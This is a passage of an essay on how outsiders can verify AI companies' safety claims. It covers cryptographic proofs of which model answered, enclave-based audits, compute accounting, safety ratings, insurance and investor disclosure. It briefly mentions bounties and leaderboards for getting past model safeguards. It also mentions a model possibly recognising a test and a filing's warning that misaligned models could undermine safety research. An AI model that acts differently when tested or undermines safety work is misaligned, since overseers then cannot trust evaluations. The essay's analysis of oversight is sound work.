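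Most leading models have secret weights, so outsiders have to test them over the internet. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers of such a service have no guarantee that the intended model produced the answer. The version that earns a score can also differ from the one people get. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena ranking for Llama 4 Maverick, but an experimental version tuned for conversation had earned it. The released version ranked far lower. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but people could compare the two only because the released weights were public.

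Repetition can't reach

- models that a developer hasn't released, or uses only internally;
- versions without the usual safeguards, which produce many of the scores in system cards;
- records of real use, such as the coding tasks OpenAI replayed with GPT-6 Astra;
- safeguards that the developer changes after the test.

The last of these means that a successful repetition is good evidence only about the day someone ran it.

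### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can help detect substituted models. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users today can't tell whether a routing service has secretly switched to another model to save money, or whether an attacker has tampered with the reply. FlashProve uses a zero-knowledge proof, which is data that lets a checker confirm that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret numbers in it.

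The process has four steps.

1. The provider computes a short fingerprint of the model's weights and publishes it. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the provider can't later pass off different weights as the ones behind the fingerprint.
2. The model answers a user's prompt in the ordinary way.
3. The provider's computer goes back over the exchange and produces a proof that the committed weights generated this reply.
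4. The user's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint. The user learns which model answered, but nothing about its weights.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how much time, storage and computing the method requires. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. The provider does most of the computing, because proving a reply takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as generating it.

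Proving which AI model produced an answer has become much faster. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary use. According to Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof of the model Anthropic tested took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about 9 seconds when it handles requests in batches.

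A provider would also only need to prove a sample of its replies. If customers demand proofs for one reply in a thousand, chosen at random after the replies arrive, proving adds only 7% to 9% to the provider's GPU time. Suppose the provider secretly answers 1% of requests with a cheaper model. After a million replies, the customers have checked 1,000, and the chance that they have missed every substitution is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

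FlashProve isn't ready for the models that matter most. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes that it handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, far too few for an agent that works for hours. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, not on Claude. The team wrote computer-checked proofs of the main security guarantees, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that there are no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other lab.

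The release fulfilled Anthropic's public commitment to build a prototype of provable inference, which is quoted in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research group FAR.AI of a May workshop on checking claims about AI. Anyone can now download the code and see whether it works, a more direct check than most pledges allow.

People who are allowed to have the weights can use methods that take less computation. *TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it writes, and another provider can verify them with a fraction of the original computation. An inspector could also run the same prompt again and compare the replies, but an honest provider's reply may not match exactly because graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Researchers at the workshop presented a prototype that deals with this problem.

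### What a proof of identity would settle

Fingerprints would be most useful if developers printed them in system cards and evaluators printed them in reports. Readers could then see which scores came from the released model and which from an earlier version. Together with proofs, fingerprints could also have settled part of the argument over Google's Deep Think, because any user could have found out which model Deep Think was running on.

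A proof shows only that certain weights produced a certain reply. It is equally valid whether the reply helps a terrorist or refuses to. It also doesn't show which filters the provider runs around the model, and SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed how much those filters can matter.

### A test inside a sealed computer

Provable inference doesn't keep a test secret from the company. Evaluators who send their questions to a company's servers risk revealing them, and a company that hands over its weights risks losing its most valuable secret. A secure enclave, a part of a computer that the chip seals off and encrypts, can protect both the questions and the weights. Even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read or change what is inside.

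Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how an audit in an enclave could work.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test.
2. The enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect. The chip signs a statement of exactly which software is running, using a secret key that nobody can extract from it.
3. The company and the auditor each check the signature. The company then sends in its encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted test, which only the enclave can unlock.
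4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
5. It adds a signed record to a public log, linking fingerprints of the model and the test to the result.

A customer could later use the model in another enclave, which would not start if the model didn't match the fingerprint in the log.

The log would also make selective disclosure harder. If the enclave publishes every result automatically, a company that runs a test five times can't show the public only its best score. This works only if the company can't practice on the same test elsewhere, which is one reason to hide the questions from the company.

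Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small version of Llama 3.1 on rented Amazon servers. The enclaves couldn't use graphics chips, so processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 and took about 110 times as long as on an ordinary graphics chip, where it cost $0.12. The researchers expect that enclaves with graphics chips could bring the cost down to around five times that of ordinary processing.

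They also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, where it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model outside the enclave. The enclave can certify that one model is a compressed copy of another, but someone still has to show that the copy is equally safe.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial Google ran in August 2026 on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, using enclaves with graphics chips. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two organizations ran tests. AVERI, a nonprofit that studies AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Neither could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the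 prompts or the answers. The trial was more realistic than one in 2024 by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, where neither side had a secret to protect because the model and the test questions were already public.

Google's trial is good evidence that two organizations can run such a test with real secrets. But Flash-Lite is one of Google's smallest models, and according to the FAR.AI summary, current enclaves generally can't handle the largest ones and offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Physical attacks matter here because the enclaves were in Google's own cloud, so the company being tested controlled the building. The evaluators also had to trust the chipmakers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that a false result would require all of them to fail. However, a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then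 leak the model or the test.

A signed result shows that this model got this score on this test, but not that the test was any good. An auditor could load ten trivial questions into an enclave and obtain a valid record of a perfect score, and the test's secrecy would make this harder for the public to notice. Publishing a few sample questions would help, as would the regulator's approval in the first step. The model may still recognize the test.

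### Counting compute and staff

Outsiders might instead check how much a company spends on safety. This wouldn't show whether the work succeeded, but a company that says safety is a priority should be able to point to the staff and computing power assigned to it. OpenAI's promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety was hard to check because nobody outside the company had the figures.

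In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose several measures that could serve as a starting point, including the number of researchers, how they spend their time and how a company divides its computing power. They designed these mainly to track how far AI systems have automated AI research. They suggest that outside groups estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources, and that governments set up confidential reporting of the more sensitive figures, perhaps publishing only industry totals.

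Such an account needs a rule for which total to divide by. Suppose a company has 100,000 GPUs, of which 60,000 serve customers, 30,000 train new models and 10,000 run research experiments. If safety researchers use 2,000 of the research GPUs, their share is 20% of research GPUs but 2% of all GPUs.

| Safety's share of | Result |
|---|---|
| All computing | 2% |
| Training and experiments | 5% |
| Experiments alone | 20% |

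All three figures are true, and a company that could choose would advertise the last one.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both less likely to do something its user didn't want and easier to sell. If the company relabels 3,000 GPUs' worth of this work as "alignment", safety's share of training and experiments rises from 5% to 12.5%, even though the work hasn't changed.

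Companies relabel expenses when it pays. In China, firms got a tax cut if their research spending passed a threshold. Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu estimated in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021) that relabeled expenses made up 24.2% of the research spending firms reported. This happened even though the firms were accountable to tax inspectors, while AI companies reporting on safety would at first be accountable to no one.

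Technical checks can't show how much of a company's computing goes to safety work. Researchers at the May workshop discussed cryptographic proofs of how much computing a training run used, and sensors for inferring what kind of work chips are doing from their power consumption. These might one day confirm a company's total, but a chip draws power in much the same way whether an experiment is meant to make a model more honest or better at programming.

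An auditor with access to project records could do better. In the example, 60% of the computing labeled as safety is relabeled work. If the auditor picks five projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked, the chance that none is relabeled is 0.4^5, about 1%. The company should also have to report work that serves both purposes in a separate category, because otherwise people will dispute how to classify every such project. This works only if people trust the auditor, and Anthropic says it can't fully discuss its research computing in public.

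### What became of the 2020 proposals

Miles Brundage, who now leads AVERI, and dozens of co-authors considered many of these problems in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They wanted developers to make claims that others could verify and recommended work on ten mechanisms to support this.

| Mechanism | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside audits | In use, mostly on the company's terms |
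| Red teaming | Routine before major releases |
| Bounties for finding bias and safety flaws | In use for getting around safeguards |
| Sharing information about incidents | Partly required by law in California |
| Audit trails | Companies keep logs, but outsiders rarely see them |
| Interpretability | In use in some of Anthropic's own audits |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Pilots |
| Secure hardware | Pilots, including Google's enclave test |
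| Precise measurement of computing power | Little public reporting by companies |
| Computing power for academics | Public programs in the US and Britain |

Companies mostly use checks that they run themselves or invite others to run. Checks that would let outsiders verify a claim with little trust in the company are mostly still in pilots, partly because enclaves couldn't use graphics chips until recently and cryptographic proofs were too slow. But computing power can be measured without a technical breakthrough, and the company only has to decide to publish the result.

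Governments could speed this up by using the tools in their own tests. NIST, the US standards agency, is collaborating with OpenMined and will use the software behind Google's trial. A regulator could also require developers to publish fingerprints now. The fingerprints would cost little, and customers could use them as soon as proofs became practical for larger models.

### What a hollow company could still do

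A company whose safety work is only symbolic can't forge a valid proof of which model produced an answer unless it breaks the cryptography or finds a flaw in the software. But it can run an unsafe model and truthfully prove which model it ran, at the same cost as a careful company. The proof therefore exposes only companies that test one model and sell another.

An enclave test with hidden questions and a public log is more demanding. A company with a bad model has to improve the model or let everyone see its score, unless the company can find an auditor with an easy test.

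Relabeling computing power as safety work costs almost nothing if nobody inspects the projects. If an auditor does, the invented company can reach 12.5% only by moving 3,000 GPUs to real safety work. At $2 an hour per GPU, that costs about $53 million a year, slightly more than the $50 million a reputation for safety was worth in the earlier examples. A careful company would spend the same amount but get research it wanted.

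## Ratings, money and prestige: how the field can reward substance

Companies do more safety work when someone rewards it, but customers, journalists and job applicants can reward only what they can see. They can easily see a published safety policy, but they don't see an engineer quietly find and fix a dangerous flaw.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when a job has several parts and an employer can measure only some of them, paying more for those parts draws effort away from the rest. Suppose a day spent on a published safety report earns a company $20,000 in goodwill, while a day spent fixing a hidden weakness saves the company $5,000 in expected losses and saves the public $50,000. The company will write the report, although the fix does more good, unless outsiders can detect the fix and reward the company with more than $15,000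 for it. If readers start to reward longer reports, the company has even less reason to fix anything.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known rating of AI companies is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year to create "reputational pressure". The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected public documents, benchmark scores and news reports up to June 3 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, graded the domains they knew about. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six results.

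| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
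| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

(An A is worth 4.0. The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but its score is just under the C+ boundary of 2.3.)

"Existential safety" covers plans for controlling future systems that are at least as capable as people. The reviewers also complained that companies had weakened their pledges to pause and that almost none let independent experts check their safety evaluations.

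### What earns a grade

The 37 indicators reward quite different things. The weights below assume that reviewers counted every indicator in a domain equally, though they were free to weight them differently.

| What the indicator scores | Indicators | Weight in the overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, policies, signatures and public statements | 18 | 50% |
| Testing, safeguards, research and other activities | 14 | 41% |
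| Results: four sets of benchmark scores and the record of serious incidents | 5 | 9% |

Deciding which indicators count as results takes some judgment. If user privacy, protection against tampering and the treatment of whistleblowers were included, that group would rise to eight indicators and 17% of the grade. Benchmark scores also tend to follow general ability, so even the results partly measure general ability.

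The mix affects the ranking. Meta finished fourth, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but did worse than both on current harms, the domain that contains all five results. Meta's products also have far more users outside China than theirs do, so they have more chances to cause a reported incident.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. A company that wanted only a good grade could therefore exaggerate what it does. But the reviewers didn't give full credit just for publishing a document. xAI had published a safety framework and still got a D for it, partly because it didn't tie its danger thresholds to release decisions.

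### The survey and the campaign

Five companies answered the survey, and they took the top five places. If answering were unrelated to rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Companies that do more safety work may be more willing to answer, but answers also give reviewers more evidence to credit, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered. xAI, which had answered the previous survey, didn't answer this one and fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers had other reasons to mark it down, including gaps in its testing and serious incidents involving its chatbot, Grok.

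In the survey, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". No other company explained how its outside testing related to internal use, so OpenAI drew the criticism.

Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely. The institute itself organized the statement, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). With equal weights, going from an F to an A on this indicator would add only 0.07 to a company's overall score, but that would have been enough to give OpenAI a C+.

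In February 2026 the institute also started an advertising campaign for AI regulation that could cost up to $8 million (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). Its index grades companies on their positions on safety laws. The institute's advocacy doesn't make the grades wrong. It publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so anyone can check it, and someone who disagrees with the institute's politics can ignore the information-sharing grade and read the risk-assessment grade. But it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, which hides how much they disagreed.

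People also drop the caveats when they repeat safety grades. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs. Yet Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, described Anthropic as the safest AI company in the world based on its C+ grade.

### When raters disagree

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. On its scale, 0% means a framework doesn't mention a principle, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a version of the study of twelve frameworks described earlier, found that the median company scored 18% overall and 0% for having an executive in charge of risk. A company could raise its score by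 adding such an executive to its framework, whether or not that person could stop a release.

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rank Anthropic first, but their agreement is weak confirmation because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measured results instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000 to reliably get past the safeguards on either the Anthropic or the OpenAI model it tested, but less than $300 for Google's or xAI's. Three weeks earlier, the Safety Index had given Google and OpenAI the same C+ for risk assessment. Both ratings can be right, since a company can test its model thoroughly and still protect it badly. For a customer worried about misuse, FAR.AI's figures are much more useful, though they cover only four models and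 one kind of danger.

Raters of companies' environmental and social records have disagreed for decades. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters and found that the correlations between pairs of them ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at above 0.9. Differences in how the raters measured the same thing accounted for 56% of the disagreement, differences in what they covered for 38%, and differences in weighting for only 6%. The paper also found that a company that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with that rater in others, which suggests that a general impression of the company influenced the scores.

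When ratings disagree, companies can choose which one to advertise, but they also find it harder to score well on all of them without doing substantive safety work. Good scores on several independent ratings are therefore better evidence of that work than the top score on one.

### Whether a bad grade improves a company

Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred American companies for *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010). KLD, a firm that rated companies for socially minded investors, had greatly expanded its coverage, giving many companies their first environmental rating. Companies with poor ratings later improved their performance on toxic emissions more than those with better ratings or none. The effect was stronger where improvement was cheap or the industry was heavily regulated.

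This is encouraging, because a company can't lower its emissions by writing a policy. But companies made the improvements that cost them least. The Future of Life Institute lists ways for companies to raise their grades "with relatively modest effort", which for several companies include publishing a safety framework or a whistleblower policy. OpenAI's list also includes a harder change, ending its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety group. A company that cared only about its grade would publish the documents before making a change like that.

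*How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2009), an earlier paper by Chatterji, David Levine and Toffel, tested whether KLD's ratings predicted pollution and violations. Companies with more environmental "concerns" later had slightly more pollution and more violations, but the "strengths" KLD credited them with predicted neither. AI raters could therefore give a bad safety record more weight than a good policy.

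### Credit for researchers

Researchers build careers by publishing new methods that appear to work. Ren and colleagues propose that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark also report its correlation with general ability. This takes little extra work because scores for many models are already public. A researcher who wanted only the credit could try different groups of models until the correlation looked low, so conferences would have to specify which models to use.

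A larger problem is unpublished work. Suppose 20 groups test a safeguard that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of getting a good result by luck. The chance that at least one group gets such a result is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If that group publishes and the others don't, readers will think the safeguard works.

Some journals accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 44% of such studies in psychology confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. AI safety journals and conferences could also accept studies this way. Someone who wanted an easy publication might then propose a low-effort experiment that was bound to fail, so reviewers would have to judge whether a failure would be informative.

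Repeating other people's experiments brings little credit. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) found that papers whose results didn't hold up were cited more than those whose results did, and that only 12% of later citations mentioned the failed replication. Employers could count a replication as a publication when they hire. To stop people from repeating only the easiest studies, funders could pay for replications of the most influential safety results.

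Prizes for finding faults are harder to win without substantive work, because someone else can check the fault. Since 2024, a program at the University of Bern called ERROR has paid reviewers to look for mistakes in influential papers, with a bonus of up to 2,500 Swiss francs for serious ones. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a general way past GPT-5's biology safeguards. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement, so OpenAI decided what the public learned. A company that wanted only publicity could announce a large prize with rules so narrow that nobody wins. A company could show good faith by publishing the rules, the number of entries and each payout, without describing the attacks.

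### Buyers of AI systems

A large customer can require evidence before it signs a contract, but most now accept less. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to get at least four things from companies selling them language models: a usage policy, a model or system card, a user guide and a way to give feedback. Agencies could also ask for test results, but a seller could meet the minimum without providing any.

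The government has also penalized a company for keeping limits on its product. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company wouldn't allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that the Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that courts have since disagreed about whether it could apply that label. Losing such a large customer is good evidence that Anthropic meant to keep those two limits. It isn't evidence of how well the company handles other risks, and competitors may respond by promising less.

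Private buyers often lack the staff to test a model. In August 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry group, began publishing free scorecards so that companies could choose a model "without running your own time-consuming and costly tests". It released the ratings first and promised the detailed test logs later, so buyers at first had ratings without the logs behind them. Leading developers are due to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), and buyers could then ask to read their findings.

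*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes that governments buy only models whose safeguards meet a minimum strength. A seller who cared only about the contract would still have to build the safeguards. But the seller might keep them on only for government customers, so the contract should also require testing of the public version.

### Insurers

An insurer loses money if it relies on a misleading label, so it has more reason than most buyers to pay for evidence. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London against losses from AI errors. Armilla tests a system before insuring it, and the policy can pay out if the system later performs much worse. The startup behind the AIUC-1 standard also tests the AI agents it insures. Other insurers would rather not cover the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from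 the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

An insurer's incentive to check a developer's safety work depends on how much the insurer could lose. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, and one whose safety work is only for show has a 2% chance. An insurer covering all of the damage would expect to pay $10 million a year for the first and $20 million for the second, so it would spend $2 million on tests to tell them apart. If the policy pays at most $50 million, the expected payments are $0.5 million and $1 million, and the tests aren't worth their price.

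Insurance is therefore likely to reward substantive work to prevent ordinary failures, but not catastrophes. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that only wanted to say it was insured could buy a policy with a low limit, so customers should ask what the policy covers and up to what amount.

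### Investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing on October 26, 2026. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). That length is weak evidence of unusual candor, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words and few people consider its computers a threat to humanity. Warnings also protect a company if investors later sue, so even a company that did no safety work would have good reason to include them.

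Some of the details are more informative than the length. Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly do its safety research, that misaligned models could undermine that work, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline. These admissions could put off buyers of its stock, and securities law penalizes false statements in a prospectus.

But investors mainly want to know about threats to their money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else and argues for a second prospectus addressed to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. If he is right, the company expects investors to see safety spending as a drawback. Before the filing, SAN's *Going public puts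 Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* raised the same worry, that stock analysts might judge the company "too safe" if OpenAI released a stronger product first.

Investors who do want to reward responsible companies may look only at a label. PitchBook (2026), which sells data to investors, gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance in a scorecard made before the filing. The score depended on the company's legal form, the founders' control and the status of its outside trustees, not on how its models behave. In 2016 the research firm Morningstar began giving investment funds one to five globes for sustainability. Samuel Hartzmark and Abigail Sussman estimated in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (2019) that the lowest-rated funds lost more than $12 billion as a result and the highest-rated gained more than $24 billion. Investors responded to the number of globes and mostly ignored the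 more detailed scores published with them.

A company seeking only investors' approval would therefore collect good ratings and set up an impressive board. Investors could instead ask what share of its computing power goes to safety, with an auditor checking what counts, or ask for a list of the launches it delayed and what each delay cost. Chief executives may resist disclosing the cost of each delay, because it would show shareholders exactly how much money safety had cost them.

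### Buying a better grade

Suppose a company starts with Mistral's grades and hires 20 people for six months to write a safety framework, a whistleblower policy, a description of how its models should behave and careful answers to the survey. At $300,000 a year each, they would cost $3 million. If these documents earned the company xAI's D for frameworks, Meta's D+ for governance and OpenAI's B- for information sharing, its score would rise from 0.33 to about 1.0. That would be enough for fifth place in the Summer 2026 index, even though its models would be no safer.

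Spending three million dollars on writing would not improve the company's standing on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The strongest safeguards FAR.AI tested took more than a year of steady investment to build. FAR.AI has kept some of its attacks secret, so the company could not rely on blocking only the published ones.
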